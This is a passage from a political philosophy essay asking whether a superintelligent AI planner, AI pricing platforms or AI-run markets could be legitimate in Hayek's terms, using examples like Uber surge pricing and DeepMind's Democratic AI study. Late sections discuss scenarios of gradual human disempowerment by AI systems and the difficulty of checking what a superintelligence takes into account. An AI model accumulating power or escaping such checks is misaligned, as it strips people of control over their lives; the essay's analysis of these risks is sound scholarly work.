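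However, the planner might want nothing for itself. Sparks and Jayaram argue in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that, for this reason, people who care about domination should welcome machines in place of officials. On Pettit's account only an agent can dominate, and Sparks and Jayaram hold that automated systems have neither wills nor intentions. When a police officer has the discretion to search anyone on "reasonable suspicion", even innocent people worry and take care to sound polite. A driver's politeness makes no difference to a red-light camera. Similarly, the loom repairer couldn't offend the planner, and it would have no relatives to give her job to.

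Sparks and Jayaram anticipate the reply that a machine merely transmits the will of its makers. They answer that the makers would at least have to fix the criteria in advance, so people would know what to expect. They think the makers' will would play no part if elected representatives adopted the system, citizens could contest its decisions, and it used only factors that everyone could accept as relevant. Without such conditions, a bank's lending algorithm carries out the bankers' wishes.

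This is a good case for the camera, but the camera applies a rule that people made. A machine told to reduce road deaths by whatever means it chose might close one street tonight, then revoke a driver's licence tomorrow and let her neighbour keep his, all for reasons that may be excellent. It would have no moods, but it would have far more discretion than any police officer. A planner would resemble this machine, because its supposed advantage over a rulebook is that it can respond to every circumstance. That is the kind of case-by-case power that Sparks and Jayaram wanted to remove.

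Even if a planner only adds up what everyone wants, its decisions may not express the people's will alone, because there are many ways of adding up and they give different answers. Suppose a town of 100 people must choose between keeping its mill open, enlarging its hospital and building a railway. Forty people rank the mill first, the hospital second and the railway last. Thirty-five rank the railway first, the hospital second and the mill last. The other 25 rank the hospital first, the railway second and the mill last.

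If the plan with the most first choices wins, the town keeps the mill. If the planner drops the plan with the fewest first choices, the hospital, and counts again, the hospital's 25 supporters move to the railway, which beats the mill by 60 to 40. If the planner compares the plans two at a time, the hospital wins, because 60 people prefer it to the mill and 65 prefer it to the railway. Everyone's preferences are the same in all three cases, so whoever picks the method after learning what people want also picks the result.

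A planner that already knew everyone's preferences could foresee how each method would affect each person, so it would lack the ignorance that Hayek thought made lawmakers impartial.

A planner with no interests of its own would still be a better ruler in one respect, since it couldn't be greedy. But people expect even disinterested rulers to show what gives them the right to rule. A trustee who manages an orphan's money gains nothing from it, yet a court still has to appoint her. Even if she is unselfish, she is exercising her judgment over someone else's life when she chooses a safe investment over a profitable one.

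Some political philosophers don't think domination requires a will. Dorothea Gädeke, whose view Sparks and Jayaram discuss, thinks laws and social conditions can dominate people by giving them a lower standing, even when no particular person is there to exploit it. By that definition, a planner's subjects might be unfree whether or not the planner has a will. But the same idea would support Roberts's complaint that markets dominate people without any master, so it can't easily explain why the market should be acceptable if the planner isn't.

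Hayek offered a choice between the market's impersonal forces and the "arbitrary power of other men", but a superintelligent planner is not obviously either. It isn't a man, and an order addressed to the loom repairer by name is hardly an impersonal force. A defender of the planner might say that Hayek's warning doesn't apply to machines.

The wording of *The Road to Serfdom* suggests otherwise. The people Hayek accuses of an incomplete rationalism refuse to yield to forces that they neither understand nor can recognize as "the conscious decisions of an intelligent being". They would apparently put up with a hardship more willingly if some intelligence had decided on it. Hayek regarded that preference as the mistake. Someone who resents the market because nobody is in charge, and who would gladly obey a superintelligence because something finally is, has the attitude he was criticizing. (Whether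 the machine would be conscious makes little difference here, since its subjects would have to obey it in either case.)

He gave another reason in the same chapter, which applies to machine planners as well as human ones. He wrote that individual freedom cannot be reconciled with "the supremacy of one single purpose" to which the whole of society is permanently subject. He made an exception for wars and other temporary disasters, but not for conquering unemployment. A planner that balanced many goods would not be pursuing a single purpose in the crude sense, but it would still need one set of weights for everybody. In a market, the loom repairer can give up wages to live near her parents while the bus driver moves away for money, and nobody has to decide which of them has the better priorities. The planner could respect both preferences when they are compatible, but when they conflict over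 the same house or job, it would use its weights to choose between them.

The case for calling the planner a ruling will is therefore stronger. The planner compares outcomes for particular people, selects one and has the power to impose it, whether or not it has feelings or ambitions. Hayek's argument requires that there be no such chooser. The exceptions are planners with very little to decide. A machine that drew lots for every job would choose nobody's outcome, and one that carried out detailed instructions would leave the choice with the people who wrote them, who would then be the "other men".

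| Ground for accepting the market | Does it pass to a single planner? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good use of knowledge | Possibly | It depends on the planner's ability, and supports taking advice more than obeying orders |
| Freedom to refuse and go elsewhere | No | Every alternative comes from the same planner |
| Power in many hands | No | A single planner concentrates it by definition |
| General rules known in advance | In part | Its aim can be public while its orders remain unpredictable |
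| Correction by rivals and bankruptcy | No | No rival can show its mistakes or replace it |
| A legislature that can change the rules | Conditionally | Members must be able to judge it without its help |
| No ruling will | No | It selects outcomes for particular people and imposes them |

### The same allocation, by order

The ground most likely to pass to a planner is the market's results. To test whether results could be enough, imagine two countries with identical people and resources. One has a market. In the other, a planner works out exactly what the market would have produced and orders it. In both countries, the mill closes on the same Friday, the loom repairer ends up cleaning offices on £12,000 a year instead of £30,000, and the shops sell the same bread at the same price. Has anyone in the second country lost anything by having a planner instead of a market?

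If only results matter, the loom repairer is no worse off under the planner, and a few things may even have improved. No foreman can demand favours from her, because no foreman decides whether she keeps her job. She also has an office she can write to. Where a full explanation isn't feasible, Abiri recommends giving people a short letter of reasons after an important decision and a predictable way to have it reconsidered, neither of which the market can provide.

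The letter would be awkward to write, however. Restoring her old income would cost £18,000 a year, less than a fifth of a penny for each of 10 million citizens. The planner knew this and decided against it. It could say that the market would have done the same, but nobody forced it to copy the market, and every morning it decides again not to restore her income. In the first country, parliament could also have taxed people to help her, so its members share some responsibility for leaving her poor. But only in the second country has anyone considered her case and decided that she should get £12,000.

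The loom repairer has also lost a choice, although this is harder to see because she would have taken the same job anyway. In the first country she took the cleaning job after turning down two others, while in the second the planner told her to take it. Suppose a waiter can predict perfectly what each customer will order and brings it without asking. Customers may enjoy this for an evening. But if he also decides when and with whom they eat, and there is no other restaurant, they no longer choose their dinners, even though they get every dish they would have chosen.

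How serious this is depends on what would happen if she changed her mind. If the planner copies the market's results only because they suit its present aims, her coming to prefer the bakery would have no effect unless the planner approved. If it instead tracks people's choices, her orders would change whenever she would have taken a different job in the market, and her wishes would influence her life about as much as they do in the first country. But she would still depend on the planner continuing to track them, and today's identical allocation wouldn't prevent it from stopping tomorrow. In the first country, her wishes would lose their influence in this way only if thousands of employers and shopkeepers changed their behaviour at once.

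The experiment also becomes harder to sustain over time. People learn what they want partly by choosing badly, and people in the second country no longer get that practice. Danaher worries that people who rely on algorithms for guidance may become recipients of good decisions instead of agents who understand and shape their own lives. After thirty years of orders, the loom repairer's daughter may never have looked for work or turned down an offer. The planner could still calculate what she would have chosen if she had lived in a market, but those would be the choices of a person who doesn't exist.

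The second country would regain most of what it had lost if the planner's makers could guarantee that it would always track people's choices, let them refuse its orders and never substitute its own judgment for theirs. The planner would then have no discretion, and it would be odd to call it a ruler. But it could never do better than the market, because it would have to reproduce the market's shortages, panics and ruined trades along with everything else. If people wanted it to spare the loom repairer, they would have to let it depart from what the market would have done, and someone would have to decide when.

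## Would it help if the AI set prices or rules instead of outcomes?

An AI could change the loom repairer's life without ordering her to take a job. It could set the wages and prices she faces and leave the choice to her, much as Lange's board would have done. It could write the laws and let people do as they liked within them. Or there might be no planner, only a market in which most of the traders were AIs. Each arrangement preserves something she would lose under a planner that assigned jobs. How much it preserves depends on who makes the decisions, who can foresee the results and who can leave.

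### A company that sets everyone's price

Ride-hailing companies already use programs to set prices for buyers and sellers who never bargain with each other. In *On the wisdom of algorithmic markets*, Thornton and Danaher describe Uber's "surge" pricing, drawing on an earlier study of 54 million sessions on its app in four American cities in 2015. When more people wanted rides than nearby drivers could provide, Uber's program multiplied the base fare, sometimes by five or more. The higher price led some riders to give up and gave some drivers a reason to work. As the shortage eased, the multiplier came down.

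Suppose the base fare for a trip is $10 and the program multiplies it by *m*. In one district, 100 − 30*m* people want the trip and 10 + 15*m* drivers are willing to make it. At the base fare, 70 people compete for 25 drivers. If the program doubles the fare, 40 people still want to travel and 40 drivers will take them.

So far this resembles the tin market, except that Uber's program never let the multiplier fall below 1. On a quiet afternoon, when only 40 − 30*m* people want the trip, a fare of about $6.70 would match riders to drivers. The program would still charge $10, so ten people would travel and 15 drivers would wait. It also rounded the multiplier to fixed steps. If the steps were tenths, two riders in almost identical conditions, with multipliers of 1.24 and 1.26 before rounding, would pay $12 and $13.

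Uber's former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Thornton and Danaher reject this because drivers in Hayek's market would name their own prices. An Uber driver who knows that a concert will end early can wait outside, but he can't offer the crowd a cheaper ride home. They conclude that a marketplace like Uber's is closer to central planning than to the market Hayek defended, though not the same as either.

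Their other example is Google's auctions for search advertising, where bidders name prices but Google still decides a great deal. It scores the quality of each advertisement, so the highest bid can lose, and it bans some content. It also gives charities free advertising but limits each of their bids to $2. Before the 2017 British election, an Alzheimer's charity lost its place at the top of the results because the three main parties were bidding for the phrase "dementia tax".

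Even if a company removed the minimum fare, the rounding and the bidding limit, Thornton and Danaher think the prices would probably still fall short, for two reasons. A pricing program stands between buyers and sellers and relies on its designers' assumptions about what those buyers and sellers want. It can also use only machine-readable data that the designers thought relevant, whereas much of the knowledge Hayek cared about is tacit or subjective.

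The second reason is overstated. A rider who closes the app after seeing a $20 fare reveals something about what the trip is worth to her without putting it into words, and Uber recorded such refusals. Supermarket customers reveal their preferences in the same way, since they can't haggle either. But the program can't learn from offers that nobody is allowed to make. That is a good objection to Uber's rule against drivers setting fares, though a different program could let drivers set them.

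Uber also doesn't plan the whole economy. A rider sees the fare before she agrees to it, and if she dislikes it she can take a bus or try another app. Brennan-Marquez and Susser, in *Privacy, Autonomy, and the Dissolution of Markets*, find this freedom to leave less reassuring. Platforms, companies that connect buyers with sellers or users with each other, become more useful as more people join them, so they tend towards monopoly. They are also hard to leave, since a driver with 4,000 good ratings, for example, may have to start with none on another platform.

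### Efficiency without freedom

Brennan-Marquez and Susser observe that defenders of markets have usually argued both that markets leave people free to choose and that they use resources efficiently. The two justifications seemed to support each other because a market gets its information from people's choices. Platforms can get that information in another way, so they can use resources efficiently without leaving people free to choose.

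Like Hayek, they think computers could manage the calculations, but that getting people to keep supplying accurate information is harder. In a market, people supply it by trading. A platform can instead collect it by watching them, without asking, paying or even telling them.

Brennan-Marquez and Susser borrow an example from the economists Eric Posner and Glen Weyl. A planning machine learns from a woman's phone that she exercises and often calls her parents, from her viewing history that she likes animated films, and from her searches that she is interested in climate regulation. It infers that a Prius is the right car for her and has one delivered to her door. She may love the car, but she didn't choose it, and the machine didn't need a market to find out that she would want it.

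This picture exaggerates a trend, as they acknowledge, but it shows that prices protect privacy, an advantage Hayek's defenders rarely mention. The tin sellers did not need to know anything about the canners' private lives. A system that replaces prices with surveillance may allocate goods just as well and still leave people with much less privacy.

Companies can also use surveillance to charge each customer a different price. Suppose a ride costs a company $8 to provide and is worth $16 to one customer and $9 to another. If the company must charge a single price, it does best at $16, and the second customer stays at home. If it can guess what each will pay, it charges $16 and $9, and both travel. Economists would call this more efficient because one more worthwhile trip takes place, but the company keeps the entire gain from both trips.

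People also learn less about scarcity from personal prices. When the price of tin doubled, everyone who used tin had reason to use less. A rider who pays $16 for an $8 trip may learn only that the company expected her to pay that much.

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025 requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. It doesn't apply when a ride-hailing company uses location data only to calculate a fare from a trip's distance and duration. Customers who see the notice don't learn what other people are paying or which facts about them raised the price. In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, described pricing tools that can draw on a customer's location or browsing history, but did not measure how much the resulting prices differed.

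Personal prices would be much more dangerous if one superintelligence set every price in the economy. Suppose it wants the loom repairer to work in the hospital laundry. It could cut her wage, and no one else's, to £40 a week in every other job, and triple her rent until she takes the laundry job. She would still be choosing, but only as the shopkeeper chooses to open the safe, and Hayek would call this coercion.

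His remedy for the owner of the only spring in the oasis was to make him treat all customers alike. If the AI likewise had to set the same wage for every loom repairer in the country, it could not single one out, and those who most wanted to stay in the trade could do so by accepting lower pay. But it could still cut the wage for all of them, and none could find an employer who ignored its prices. Uniform prices would let a repairer choose her work again, though she would still depend on whoever controlled the AI.

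### A superintelligence that only writes the rules

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a more limited role for a superintelligence in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He started from the legal principle that judges should follow earlier decisions. He had always seen this as mere respect for the past, since later judges ought to know more. Then he learned that its purpose is to make the law predictable, so people can sign a contract knowing how a court will treat it. He came to think that the law exists less to perfect the world than to let people plan their own lives.

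Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence could help people in the same way, by giving them a world with better rules, "stable and understandable enough that people can manipulate them". He wrote that nobody prays to gravity to spare an aeroplane, because people know that gravity has no exceptions, so they study it and build better wings. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagines the superintelligence setting up such rules, fading into the background and finally disappearing when nobody needs it any more. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky make the related but less ambitious argument that algorithms taking over social functions should be predictable to the people they govern.

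This proposal deals with opacity better than a planner does. The loom repairer might never understand why the superintelligence preferred one law of contract to 10,000 others, but she could still read the law, work out what it required and decide what to do. A commenter on the post made the general point that people can understand a rule even if they can't understand the process that produced it. Another remarked that Hayek had already made the whole argument for predictable law.

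But some rules would be much harder to state than the law of gravity. To enforce a rule like "No one may die in an accident", something would have to judge which risks to prevent and when to step in. If a superintelligence did the judging, people would be living under its decisions again. The post's commenters raised a similar worry, that improved rules might be so complicated that only an intelligent being could apply them. The proposal therefore works best for rules that ordinary courts could enforce.

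### Can a rule-maker know too much?

Hayek thought that lawmakers could be impartial because they didn't know whom their laws would help, and a superintelligence might know exactly that. Suppose it is choosing between two laws for workers who lose their jobs. Law A gives them a lump sum, and law B gives them a longer period of notice. It predicts the following incomes five years later:

| | Loom repairer | Mechanic at the next mill |
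|---|---|---|
| Law A, a lump sum | £26,000 | £14,000 |
| Law B, longer notice | £14,000 | £26,000 |

A parliament choosing between these laws would be deciding how to treat people who lose their jobs. The superintelligence would also be deciding which of these two people will be better off, even though neither law names them.

Yudkowsky discusses a case that helps to show what is wrong with this. An AI acts to ensure that you have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by your own efforts, so it gives you $250. The AI seems to have helped very little, but your work made no difference to how much money you ended up with. If you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole million.

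Now suppose the AI gives you $1,000,000 regardless of what you will do, and you earn another $999,750. You end up with $1,999,750, and every dollar you earned made you a dollar richer. In one sense this AI has helped you far more, yet it has left you more control over your future.

The same test applies to laws. If the superintelligence chose law B because it wanted the loom repairer to end up with £14,000, it might have chosen a different law had it expected her to work harder. Her efforts would then be part of its calculation instead of a way for her to change the result. If it chose law B because longer notice generally helps people find work, and would have chosen it whatever she was like, then she can change the result through her efforts in the ordinary way. The law and her income are the same in both cases, but the superintelligence reached its decision differently.

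Yudkowsky accepts that this is an odd concern, but thinks people may reasonably have it. He suggests that someone might accept the $250 from an AI that had predicted the outcome in less detail. So the designers could partly solve the problem by letting the superintelligence forecast only how a law would affect large groups, much as universities hide students' names from examiners. It would still have to choose between groups, as parliaments do, but not between individuals such as the loom repairer and the mechanic.

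People would then need to know that the AI had kept to this restriction, and they could not tell from reading the law. An examiner's colleagues can see that the names are missing from the exam scripts, but checking what a superintelligence had taken into account would be far harder, particularly if it could work out the missing details from the data it had.

Even a superintelligence might be unable to predict individual lives forty years ahead, and many of the people then living under its laws would not have been born when it wrote them. A rule-maker that wrote its laws once and then disappeared would therefore soon meet Hayek's requirement that it not know whom its laws will help. But nobody could ask it to repair a law that turned out badly. If it stayed to make repairs, it would know at each revision whom the change would help. It would be safer for people to make the revisions themselves,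 with the superintelligence proposing alternatives and explaining what each would do.

### Putting a machine's rule to the vote

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, tried a small version of this. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, they had an AI design a rule for sharing money and then let people vote on it.

Four people play together. In each round, one of them (the "head" player) receives 10 coins and the other three receive the same smaller number, or also 10 in the equal version. Everyone decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and then a rule determines how to divide it. The researchers began with three familiar rules:

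- The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share of the fund.
- The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 coins for every coin they put in.
- The liberal egalitarian rule pays people according to the fraction of their coins they put in, so a player who gives 2 out of 2 gets as much as one who gives 10 out of 10.

Suppose the head player has 10 coins and the other three have 2 each. The table shows what they have at the end of a round if those three contribute everything.

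| Rule | Head contributes everything: head / each other player | Head keeps everything: head / each other player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.4 / 6.4 | 12.4 / 2.4 |
| Libertarian | 16 / 3.2 | 10 / 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 6.4 / 6.4 | 10 / 3.2 |

Both egalitarian rules would make the poorer players much better off if the head player contributed, but they give him a reason not to. Under the libertarian rule he has a reason to contribute, but the others stay poor.

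To look for a better rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how earlier participants had played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. They tested it on new people, who played ten rounds under each of two rules, labelled only "referee A" and "referee B", and voted for the one they preferred. Each rule's chance of being used in the final rounds was its share of the four votes.

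The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. The researchers also trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund and paid them £2 for each vote they won. New players preferred the AI's rule to the trained players' divisions by 63.3% to 36.7%. The AI's rule did worst when inequality was greatest, winning 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, but the difference was too small to show that either was more popular.

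The winning rule was fairly easy to understand. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, it paid people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. Because the program had no memory, the researchers could draw the whole rule as a chart, so people could see what it rewarded without following the training process.

A second AI shows why this was not simply a majority taking a rich player's money. Koster and colleagues trained it on simulated players who only tried to maximise their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, its rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. Human head players responded by keeping their coins, which left even the poorer players worse off, and 57.2% of participants preferred the first AI's rule. The head player couldn't leave the game,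 but being able to refuse to contribute protected him better than his single vote did.

People living under a superintelligence's rules would need a similar way to withhold their cooperation. They would also find it harder to cast an informed vote. The players could try both rules in half an hour, and they lost at most a few pounds if they chose badly. A country can't live under each of two property laws for ten years and then go back and choose. If voters had to rely on the superintelligence's own forecast of each law's effects, the vote would give them less control than it appeared to.

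The AI's designers also chose its goal, which was to maximise votes. This could lead to what Koster and colleagues call the tyranny of the majority in a setting where the minority can't withhold anything. They say that the result does not support "AI government", and that elected people should decide which policies to put into practice.

In related work published in 2025, Koster and other researchers trained an AI to distribute a shared resource to maximise the players' total earnings rather than the votes it received. They then studied what the AI did and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain to people. The rule worked about as well as the AI, and the players liked it better. In that game at least, people could benefit from what the AI discovered without having to accept decisions they couldn't understand.

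### When the traders are AIs

In a market where AIs did most of the buying and selling, no single agent would set the prices or write the rules. As in Hayek's market, nobody would have chosen the outcome, but it could still be terrible for people.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why markets serve people. People in rich countries can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by providing it. That money comes from customers, most of whom have it because somebody pays them to work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is around 70% of it. Companies therefore have to please people both as workers and as customers.

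If AIs can do nearly every job better and more cheaply, this dependence weakens, even if no AI seizes power or wants it. A company that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that lets AIs make decisions faster. Young people will have less reason to spend years learning a trade that AIs may soon take over. Strikes lose their force when the employer doesn't need the strikers, as do boycotts when customers have little to spend.

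Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In one, relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their influence shrinks. Suppose people spend 70 in an economy of 100, then the economy grows to 1,000 and their spending rises to 100. They can buy more than before, but their share of the economy has fallen from 70% to 10%. The other 90% might go to building computers and running calculations that serve no human purpose.

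In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs. AI companies might bid up the price of the land and energy that people use. If the loom repairer's income rose from £100 to £140 a week while her rent rose from £25 to £125, she would have £15 left for everything else, compared with £75 before. Films and conversation might cost almost nothing by then, but she would still have to buy food with that £15. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on a system they neither understand nor influence.

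The loom repairer would not be coerced by Hayek's definition. No one would be threatening her or trying to make her serve their purposes, because no one would have any use for her. Nor would she have a master in Pettit's sense. She could refuse any offer and go to another seller, but this freedom is of little use to someone with nothing to sell. So people can have good reason to reject an outcome even when no one's will has imposed it. Some of the market's claim to acceptance must come from its dependence on the people who live under it.

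If citizens held shares in every AI company, or the state taxed the profits and paid everyone an income, people would still have money and companies would still want to please them. Kulveit and colleagues agree that such measures could keep people comfortable, but doubt they would last. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies instead of its citizens' work has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could also use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and so weaken the taxes and laws meant to protect people.

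The reply is stronger than Kulveit and colleagues allow in one respect. Someone has to own the growing share of the economy that does nothing for people. If human shareholders own it, they can presumably sell their shares and spend the money on something they want, so the more likely danger is that a few of them own nearly everything. Most of the economy could serve no human purpose only if AIs in effect owned property themselves, which Kulveit and colleagues consider possible, or if competition forced the owners to reinvest forever. A law against AIs owning property would prevent the first, if governments could enforce it.

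*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and says that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is questionable, since people losing their livelihoods may vote for politicians who promise to stop the process, and companies may have fewer customers to pay for the next generation of AI. But a slow loss of influence might not provoke much resistance, especially if most people were getting richer at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues describe how the process could happen but don't estimate how likely it is, so their argument supports taking precautions more than it supports a forecast.

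A market of AIs might also have fewer independent participants than it seems to. If three companies supplied the models behind a million AI traders, one company could change how a third of them behaved with a single update. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, describe how today's algorithms hide a company's influence in a similar way. They argue that these algorithms resemble bureaucracies because they sort people into categories, and markets because they adjust to how people respond. A company chooses what its algorithm is designed to maximise, such as the time people spend watching videos or the amount they buy, but the algorithms' defenders sometimes borrow from Hayek and present the results as the combined judgment of the crowd.

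Their example of credit in the United States shows how this can make a decision harder to challenge. Until the 1970s, lenders openly used characteristics such as sex, race and neighbourhood to decide who could borrow. The practice was unjust, but anyone could see it on a map, and people in the excluded districts knew they had a common grievance. After the law forbade this, lenders turned to individual scores. Some newer systems use signals as weak as the average charge of an applicant's phone battery. If such a system turns an applicant down, she doesn't know which category she is in or who else is in it, so she has nobody to organise with. If a market of AIs stopped lending to former mill workers in this way, the loom repairer might take a rejection for bad luck.
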